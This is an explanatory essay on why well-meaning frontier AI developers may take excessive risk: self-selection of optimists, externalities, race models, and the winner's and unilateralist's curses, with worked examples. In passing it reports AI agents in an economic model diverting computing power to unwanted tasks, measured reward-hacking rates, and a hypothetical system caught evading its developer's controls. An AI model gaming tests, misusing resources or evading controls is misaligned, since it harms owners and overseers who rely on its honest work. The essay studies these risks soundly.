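# Selection of optimists and the unilateralist's curse in frontier AI development

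## How can well-meaning developers take too much risk with AI?

People who think advanced artificial intelligence is safe are more willing to build it than people who think it is dangerous. If those who build it have underestimated the danger, the public may face more risk than it would accept, even when no developer is greedy or careless.

Suppose ten teams can each build a new AI system. All ten want what is best for everybody, and they agree that the benefits would justify up to a 5 percent chance that building the system causes a public disaster within ten years of its release. They disagree only about how likely that disaster is, with estimates of 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 18 percent. The team that estimates 3 percent builds the system, and the other nine decline. Since one system is enough to cause the disaster, the nine refusals don't protect anyone. If the errors in the ten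 estimates roughly cancel, the best guess at the true probability is their average, 10 percent. The public then bears twice the risk that any of the teams, including the one that built the system, would knowingly have accepted.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case with the same structure, in which twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and sprays. Letting any one party act alone does no damage when the project is good. If the true figure for the AI system had been 2 percent, nine teams would have been too timid, and the boldest would have secured the benefits for everyone. But the ten teams have no corresponding protection against a team that is too bold.

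### Frontier AI and the people it could harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program built for one job, the same system can write software, work through a proof and operate a computer. Few companies can afford to train one. At the end of 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three within ten days: Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China also build large models.

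Some of these developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model is about as capable at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. So only a very small group has a given capability at first, but that group may grow quickly.

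The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. The risk he took was largely his own. By contrast, the disasters people fear from frontier AI, such as an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped to design or a system that escapes human control, would mostly strike people who never worked for the developer, bought its shares or used its product. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard loss of control as a threat to humanity's survival. If they are right, nearly everyone alive is exposed to that risk without a say in whether to take it.

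### The private and the social level of risk

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision, with no payment to or from the decision-maker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, externalities give AI companies less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models breaches of AI systems in which a firm loses *L* with probability *p* and outsiders lose a further *e* times as much. The firm's expected loss is *pL*, and society's is (1 + *e*)*pL*. If *L* is $100 million, *p* is 5 percent and *e* is 3 (illustrative values), the firm expects to lose $5 million and society $20 million. If the firm gains $10 million by deploying the system and nobody else gains anything, it deploys, although society's expected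 loss exceeds the gain.

The privately best level of risk is the point where a little more risk would add as much to the developer's expected losses as to its expected gains. The socially best level is the same point calculated for everyone's gains and losses together. Neither is zero, because a technology with large benefits is worth some danger. For a single yes-or-no decision, we can compare the developer's and society's risk thresholds, the highest probability of catastrophe at which each would still go ahead. Suppose a system would bring society benefits worth 100 and a catastrophe would do harm worth 2,000. Society breaks even at 100/2,000, or 5 percent, the figure the ten teams used. A selfish developer that collects a fifth of the benefits and bears a hundredth of the harm would gain 20 from the system and lose 20 in a catastrophe, so it would go ahead at any probability below 100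 percent.

Developers take too much risk when their share of the benefits is larger than their share of the harm. A developer that received a hundredth of the benefits and bore a hundredth of the harm would make the same choice as society. The mismatch remains even in disasters that would kill the developers too. An engineer at a leading company would lose as much as anyone else, but she weighs that loss against pay and status that other people do not get, and she may also think the company would build the system without her.

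*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a model to show that the market can produce too much AI risk even when investors judge the danger correctly. In the model, firms buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents, which divert part of it to tasks the owners never wanted. The more the agents divert in total, the higher the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each owner is too small to affect that probability and so treats it as given when deciding how much capacity to buy, but the owners' combined purchases do affect it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that in the version with one industry, under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity leaves people better off.

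With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's numerical example, extra AI capacity in one industry makes the other industry's product relatively scarce, so its price rises and the agents there return to useful work. Total diversion falls, which means the market has been investing too little. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version, and their central answers implied low diversion and little extra danger from the common risk. This is weak evidence, and Pinter himself calls the exercise exploratory. The reversal is a more serious reason for caution, because it shows that an externality gives reason to suspect too much risk, but each case still has to be checked.

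The ten teams have no externality problem, because they count a stranger's loss exactly as they count their own, and their threshold is already society's 5 percent. But the decision also depends on the probability, which each team has to estimate for itself. A well-meaning developer can therefore use the right threshold and still take too much risk because its estimate is wrong.

### Who enters, and who sets the pace

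The argument about AI developers has two steps, and either can hold without the other. Optimists are more likely to enter the field. The most optimistic developers can then decide whether a risky system gets built, or how soon.

Economists call the first step self-selection. People choose whether to enter an activity, so those who enter differ from those who don't. Suppose that a hundred groups once had the skill and money to enter the field, and that their estimates of the risk averaged 20 percent. The ten teams in the example are those that found the odds tolerable enough to hire staff and start work, and their estimates average 10 percent. Entry therefore lowers the estimate by ten points before anyone decides about a particular system, and the contest among the ten lowers it by another seven, to 3 percent.

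The difference affects which remedies work. If the ten teams shared their estimates and agreed to act on the average, they would cancel the effect of the boldest team but not the effect of entry. With a threshold of 15 percent instead of 5, all ten would agree to build, even though the hundred groups together would have decided against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the book's website, they write that some people in 2015 did worry that such a system would be hard to control, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." They say they spoke to many of the eventual founders beforehand. This is testimony from committed participants, and it doesn't include a count of who stayed out or their reasons. The claim also fits poorly with the essay's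 own observation that several heads of AI companies have publicly given high estimates of the chance of catastrophe and kept building. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of these people do not feel what they say. They may be right, but discounting high estimates while counting low ones as support makes the claim hard to test.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. For self-selection, an optimist is someone who estimates a lower risk than the people who stayed out. A founder who puts the danger at 15 percent sounds alarming to most people, but is still an optimist compared with a colleague who said 60 percent and went into another line of work.

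The second step does not require any founder to be unusual. Rendall and colleagues observe that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. In practice, they more often affect how fast development moves than decide a single yes-or-no question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, so one company's confidence can lead others to release sooner.

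Events in the autumn of 2026 partly fit that description. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that called for slower progress, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Releases continued. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, counts twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. Some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same, but Amodei rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). However, the number of releases is a poor measure of danger, since some of these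 models are small and cheap. Companies that agreed exactly about the risk might also refuse to stop alone. The episode shows that developers watch each other's pace, but not that the most optimistic developer sets it.

### Optimism about profit, skill and safety

A founder can be optimistic about profit (her company will make money), about skill (her team will do the work better and more safely than others would), or about public safety (the technology is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it). The ten teams differed only about public safety, but much of the evidence people bring to the argument concerns profit or skill.

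Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the head of a bold new company will tend to overestimate its chances of success, because people who do so are the ones who try. They use this to help explain why AI companies underrate the danger. The claim about business is plausible, but it applies to safety only if people who overrate their commercial prospects also underrate public hazards, and that would need evidence. The same essay quotes a founder who seems to have judged the two separately, predicting that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies."

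Experience also corrects excessive optimism about profit more readily than excessive optimism about safety. Investors who overestimate profits lose money, and the remaining investors learn from it. But if the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that none occurs, and a reckless developer's record can then look just like a careful one's.

Optimism about profit can raise public risk even if founders are no more hopeful about safety than anyone else. It draws more companies into the field, and each additional company is another chance that someone will underestimate the danger.

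Optimism about one's own skill complicates the picture most, because it can make a developer who is pessimistic about AI move fastest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two parties who would both suffer if advanced AI went wrong. If one party believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the readier it is to move first. The decisive developer, meaning the one whose choice settles whether or how fast a risky system is built, might then be pessimistic about AI and confident only in itself.

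Such confidence is sometimes justified, since developers do differ in safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests by the start-up Gray Swan. The rate of reward hacking, where a system exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models came first in resisting malicious instructions hidden in a text. These tests don't come close to measuring catastrophic risk, but they suggest how several companies could each believe they are the safest, since each can find a test on which it does well.

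### What would have to be true

These effects matter in practice only if developers' low estimates of the probability of catastrophe are mistaken. The people who work closest to the systems may know things their critics do not, and that could explain why their estimates differ. A belief gap, the difference between developers' and other people's estimates, therefore does not show which side is wrong.

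One developer's choice also has to change the outcome. If a rival would have built the same system four months later, the optimist may have done little more than bring the danger forward by four months, though that could matter if others would have used the time for safety research. The harm must also be hard to prevent or reverse once a developer has decided. Bostrom and colleagues find that the problem persists in a milder form when others can undo the action, because they waste effort undoing it and may notice the damage late.

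Governments could in principle intervene before that point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calculate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, so much of it is subject to one country's law. But governments may lack the legal power to intervene. In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, and Hashim and colleagues thought legislation along those lines possible early in 2027.

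Finally, the estimates have to fall on both sides of the risk threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, all ten teams decline to build, and if it is 20 percent, all ten are willing to, so it doesn't matter in either case which team is the most optimistic.

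## Do developers accept more risk because of their beliefs or their values?

The ten teams shared a risk threshold of 5 percent, so they could reach different decisions only if their risk estimates differed. Real developers may also differ from the public in how much risk they would accept. Someone who builds a system that others would refuse to build may think it is safer than they do, or may want its benefits more. Better evidence might change the mind of a developer who underestimates the danger, but it will do little to sway one who already agrees with the critics about the danger and builds anyway.

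### The decision rule

Let *B* be what a person gains from building the system if all goes well, and *L* what she loses if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not building it. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, her expected gain is (1 − *p*)*B* and her expected loss is *pL*. Building is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pL*, which rearranges to

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is her risk threshold. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, it is 1 percent. A founder who would lose just as much in a catastrophe but gain ten times as much from success has *B* = 10 and a threshold of 10/109, or about 9 percent. The ten teams' 5 percent threshold comes from the same formula, with *B* = 100 and *L* = 2,000 − 100 = 1,900.

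Suppose the founder and her critic both put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent. She builds and he would not, because of a value gap. If she instead had his threshold of 1 percent but estimated the probability at 0.5 percent, she would still build, this time because of a belief gap. Beliefs determine the estimate and values determine the threshold, but an outsider who sees only her decision can't tell which one differs from the critic's. He learns only that her odds of catastrophe, *p*/(1 − *p*), are lower than *B*/*L*. Cutting those odds to a tenth has the same effect on her decision as multiplying the gain, *B*, by ten.

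Values in this sense include a person's own stake in pay and status, her concern for strangers and her dislike of gambling. But the threshold also depends on her beliefs about the benefits of AI. A founder who expects AI to cure most diseases has a larger *B*, and therefore a higher threshold, which she might lower if somebody persuaded her that the cures were unlikely. So two people can care about the same things and agree on the probability of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to build.

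### How much risk could the benefits justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a simple model to ask how long a society should keep using an AI technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of ending humanity. To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. He estimates that multiple at about 6 for the average American, based on roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. In the model, the society should stop using the technology when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

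How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). At γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. The society uses the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. At γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 3, it accepts a risk of only 2 percent.

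The acceptable risk falls so steeply because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's numbers and γ = 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A single gamble on unlimited wealth could therefore add at most 1 to well-being, while losing it would take away 6. Under the decision rule, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of losing is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. At γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the threshold is about 8 percent.

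The estimate of the danger matters just as much. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is below today's 6, so the society should stop at once at all three values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations, but they show how sensitive the answer is to the estimate. Under log utility, raising the annual risk from 1 to 2 percent lowers the chance of extinction that the society accepts from one in three to zero.

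Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because the ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to extra years. Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large existential risks can become acceptable, even to people who give the future a lot of weight. For a woman with 40 years left to live who would gain another 40 if AI succeeded, *B* and *L* are both 40 and the threshold is 50 percent, provided she counts only her own years and values them all equally. A founder who expects AI to defeat ageing could therefore accept far more risk than a critic who expects only higher incomes, even if they agree about the danger.

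In Jones's model, however, the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so richer people would accept less risk for the sake of growth. The heads of AI companies are rich, which by itself should make them more cautious than the public. If they in fact have a higher threshold for acceptable risk, something else has to explain it, such as a large personal share of the gains or less aversion to risk.

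Patience makes no difference in Jones's simple model because both the gain and the loss last forever. It does matter in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where extinction risk can build up over time. A planner in that model who wants the best for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run risk looks almost negligible, particularly if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth.

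### Rivals who agree about the danger

So far the developer has decided as if refusing to build kept everyone safe. But if she has a rival, the danger may remain after she refuses, because the rival may build anyway. Rivalry can push developers into taking risks that none of them would take alone, even when they all estimate the danger correctly.

The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Losing to a team that avoids disaster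 is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", a measure of how much they mind a rival's victory.

Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.1 in capability, enmity is 0.4, and both facts are public. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9. That would be worth about 0.9 to the runner-up, compared with 0.6 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.25, the lead divided by the enmity, at which point the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The probability of disaster is then 75 percent, and every team knows it, whereas a team without rivals would have chosen full safety.

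Adding teams raises the risk because the leader's margin tends to shrink. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the formula that Bova and colleagues report gives an average disaster risk of 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 67 percent. Enmity is a value, but it creates danger here only because each team has rivals it could lose to.

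*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a starker result for two parties who agree about the risk. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a safe system is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other party. Deployment uses up 10, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each party would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe. The party that deploys expects to lose 120 (90 − 10 − 200 = −120). If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects to lose 200. So it deploys, although both parties would be better off if neither did.

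The expected catastrophe loss of 200 is the same whether a party leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Each party deploys as soon as the system is worth more than about 11, however bad a catastrophe would be. A developer with no rival would wait until the system was worth 233, and a planner who counted both parties' losses would wait until 456.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one party holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between racing, which carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make the technology safe. When losing control would be bad enough relative to the prize for winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. They still race when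 they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. But the disagreement between the two models is about whether one party's restraint would make catastrophe less likely, which is a factual question.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

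*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how rivalry affects three identical companies that agree about the danger. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each advance. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three have at stake.

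The three companies have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule. Each considers the danger its speed poses to its own stake but ignores the danger to the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Finishing earlier also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main version, the racing companies finish in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under the rule that is best for the three of them together.

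Gan runs the model with two assumptions about the probability of catastrophe during the takeoff at full speed:

| | 75 percent hazard | 25 percent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability when companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the difference closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it after the externality | 39% | 20% |
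| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates also responds three times as strongly to the prize. On average, the contest accounts for most of the extra risk when the hazard is 75 percent, but the externality accounts for more when it is 25 percent. The externality is a value gap because the companies agree on the facts, yet each accepts more danger than the three would accept together.

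These percentages describe the model, not the real industry. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they do, so a large role for the contest is partly built into the model. If the full-speed hazard is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest can produce that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though those figures are not for a race at full speed. The common rule also ignores losses to the public, so even 69 months may be faster than the public would choose. Each company keeps the same research share throughout, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of pacing, firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold.

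In Gan's model, a single company with good values and accurate beliefs can't lower the risk of catastrophe very far by itself. When the hazard is 75 percent and one of the three companies slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with about 6 percent if all three slow down.

### A race with human players

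Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played such a race in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

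A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on her group. Players could see their own and their rivals' accumulated risk, so they could not disagree much about it.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured in an earlier gambling task, did not significantly predict their choices. In an analysis that the researchers devised afterwards, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who were level with their rival and had last played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the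 rival had just chosen it.

The evidence that players take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

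Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that rivalry caused the risk-taking. Unsafe development also paid more in each round whatever the rival did, so players had a reason to choose it even if they didn't fear losing to their rival. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the developers. The experiment is still some evidence against the simple idea that risky development comes from people with an unusual taste for risk, at least when the stakes are small.

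### Telling the causes apart

A developer may decide to build a system because it estimates the risk to be low, because it has a high threshold for acceptable risk, or because it fears a rival. Its response to new evidence of danger can help distinguish these reasons. Suppose testers catch a new system evading its developer's controls. A developer who went ahead because of a low estimate should raise that estimate and slow down, even if others don't. One with a high threshold should admit that the danger has grown but continue until its estimate passes the threshold. One who fears a rival should also continue, but should welcome a rule that binds everybody. This test requires a record of developers' estimates before and after the evidence arrives, because a developer who dismisses the evidence and one who accepts the greater risk would both continue.

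In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster does not slow the race if the parties learn from it only that a full catastrophe would be worse than they thought, because that loss cancels out. The race slows somewhat if they learn that the system is less likely to be safe. In the numerical example above, if the chance of safety drops from 90 to 50 percent, the value at which each party deploys rises from 11 to 20. At 50 percent, a developer with no rival would wait until the value reached 2,020.

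In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei favoured slower progress for everyone but opposed stopping unilaterally, as we would expect from a developer who fears a rival. But a developer gives up little by calling for a general slowdown, and accepting a binding limit would be much better evidence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that September, doesn't provide that evidence because, as Gan points out, it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed.

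Another test is whether a founder becomes more careful when she has more of her own to lose, as she should if she takes risks because other people would bear most of the loss. For the founder with *B* = 10, raising *L* from 99 to 990 lowers the threshold from about 9 percent to 1 percent. She then stops if she puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent, but still builds if she puts it at 0.5 percent, in which case any problem lies in her estimate.

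In the *Strategic Preemption* model of a race, a larger loss for both parties does not change their decisions, but a penalty that falls only on the party that deploys does. In the same example, a penalty of 2,000 if the system proves unsafe would raise the value at which each party deploys from 11 to 233. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han casts some doubt on this remedy, because raising the players' private risk from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect on how often they chose Unsafe.

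Asking a developer to sell insurance against an AI disaster could test whether it believes its own risk estimates. Suppose an investor offers a company $2 million today in return for a promise to pay $100 million if a specified disaster occurs within ten years. A company that sincerely puts the probability at 0.5 percent has an expected payout of $500,000 and should accept. A company that privately puts it at 10 percent has an expected payout of $10 million and should refuse, even if it is still building the system because of its values or its rivals. A refusal would not prove that the company privately holds a higher estimate, because it may be short of cash or reluctant to gamble. The contract also has to cover a disaster that leaves someone alive to collect the money, so it can't directly test beliefs about the risk of extinction.

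Insurance can also help show why critics object to AI development. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that an AI breakthrough would leave poorer. In the main example, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so its own consumption falls by 25 percent. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity that would gain, and the household cannot buy it. The household may therefore oppose AI development that would be worthwhile overall. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that the formal proposition behind this last claim holds only if the model leaves out extinction. Still, the argument suggests that if a household stopped objecting once its income was insured, it probably disagreed with developers about who gains from AI rather than about the probability of catastrophe.

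## What are the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse?

The ten teams' estimates were right on average and no team was selfish, yet together they exposed the public to too much risk. Petroleum engineers noticed the same pattern in the 1960s, when their companies kept paying too much for drilling rights.

### The winner's curse

In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won almost every lease it bid for at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico. Ed Capen, who worked in its research department, recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that the company had overbid and was short of money for a couple of years. Before the next sale, each group corrected for the mistake separately, and the company ended up buying nothing. The geologists had lowered the odds of finding oil, the geophysicists had shrunk the targets, and the researchers had taken off another 30 percent or so.

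*Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, a 1971 article by Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, introduced the term "winner's curse" and explained the mistake behind it. Suppose an oil tract is worth $100 million to whichever company drills it. Five companies estimate its value at $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140 million, so they are right on average. If each bids 90 percent of its own estimate, the most optimistic company wins with a bid of $126 million and loses $26 million.

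If all five instead bid 60 percent of their estimates, the same company wins with a bid of $84 million. It makes $16 million but had expected $56 million. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, counts both outcomes as forms of the curse, because the winner is unhappy with what it bought either way. According to AAPG Explorer, Capen's company settled on bidding about 30 percent of its estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

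The winner's curse gets worse as the number of bidders grows. Suppose the estimates for the $100 million tract follow a normal distribution around the true value, with a standard deviation of $30 million. The highest of three estimates will average about $125 million, and the highest of 51 almost $170 million. Thaler quotes the three engineers as saying that a company may feel fine after beating two or three rivals, but should feel "ill" if it won against 50 others.

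A careful bidder therefore asks what the tract is probably worth if her estimate turns out to be the highest. Kagel and Levin explain in *Winner's Curse* that winning gives information about the estimate, and a bidder has to allow for it in advance. People find this difficult. Thaler describes laboratory auctions by Kagel and Levin in which groups of three to five bidders made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction. Fully rational bidders in the larger groups would have made $4.68. The players bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, although they should have become more cautious. The record of real oil leases is more mixed.

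### The unilateralist's curse

The winner of an auction pays for its own mistake, so it has a reason to learn from it, though learning can be slow. Capen says the results of a lease were often unknown for five to ten years, by which time the managers responsible had moved on. Bostrom and colleagues apply the logic of the winner's curse to people who act for the common good, where everybody bears the consequences of a mistake.

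In a model of the unilateralist's curse, *N* actors can each carry out a project. Its true value to everyone is *V\**, no matter who carries it out, and *V\** is negative if the project does more harm than good. The actors don't know *V\**, so each forms an estimate equal to *V\** plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*.

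If *V\** = −1, an actor goes ahead only if she overestimates the value by more than 1. In general, she correctly declines a harmful project with probability *F*(−*V\**). All *N* actors decline with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*, so the probability that at least one wrongly goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *F*(1) is then about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly carries out a project with *V\** = −1 about 16 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that somebody goes ahead with a very harmful, a harmful and a beneficial project:

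| Number of actors | *V\** = −2 | *V\** = −1 | *V\** = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 82.2% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 96.8% | over 99.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability for *V\** = −1 passes 50 percent with four actors, though the exact figure is just under that. The last column shows the advantage of having several actors. One actor alone would miss a good project 16 percent of the time, while five would almost never all miss it.

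These probabilities depend on the ratio of the harm to the spread of the errors, so doubling both leaves them unchanged. An extremely harmful project can therefore still tempt someone if its effects are hard enough to predict.

Even when errors are usually small, someone is likely to go ahead with a harmful action if there are enough actors. With *V\** = −3, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 0.7 percent with five actors and 74 percent with a thousand. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes this point about cooling the planet with sulfates. Most cities could probably afford it, and with that many possible actors, one would almost certainly start even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

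The ten teams fit the model fairly well. If the benefits are worth 100 and a catastrophe does harm worth 2,000, a system with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe has an expected value of 100 − 200 = −100. The boldest team puts the probability at 3 percent, so it calculates a value of 100 − 60 = +40. A team will build if its estimate is below 5 percent, half the true figure. The ten estimates have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If ten new teams made independent estimates with the same spread around 10 percent, there would be about a 75 percent chance that at least one would build. If they all relied on the same evidence, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and each extra team would add less to that chance.

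Like a bidder, an actor can allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a version of the model where the true value is uncertain and centred on zero, each of four actors should go ahead only if her estimate is above 1.

### Why unbiased estimates give a biased outcome

Every actor in the model is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. But an actor who underestimates it does nothing, and that doesn't stop an actor who overestimates it from going ahead. The errors therefore don't cancel out, and the group in effect acts on its highest estimate.

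This can happen even to a group that is too pessimistic on average. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. By Thaler's account, each jar was worth $8 and the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. An AI industry that overestimated the danger on average could likewise contain one developer that underestimated it badly. A survey that reported only the developers' average estimate would not reveal this.

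Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. According to the theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each member is more likely than not to be right and the members' errors are independent.

Suppose five actors are considering a project with *V\** = −1, and each has an 84 percent chance of judging correctly that it is harmful. They would wrongly approve it about 3 percent of the time by majority vote, and about 1 percent of the time if they acted on their average estimate. If any of them could act alone, the project would go ahead 58 percent of the time. The actors and their information are the same in all three cases, so the fact that many capable developers have studied a risk offers little reassurance if any one of them can act on its own conclusion.

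### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest, which is why Bostrom and colleagues use the case. If Austin's neighbours could have rounded up the rabbits a year later, they would have lost some time and a few crops.

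Irreversibility also matters over time, because an actor who declines this year can reconsider next year, but no one can undo a decision to go ahead. Suppose one actor assesses a project with *V\** = −1 five times, with an independent error each time. The chance that she goes ahead at some point is 58 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead when each assesses it once. In practice, a second assessment repeats many of the errors in the first, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, the chance that someone misjudges a dangerous project and goes ahead grows the longer the project remains possible.

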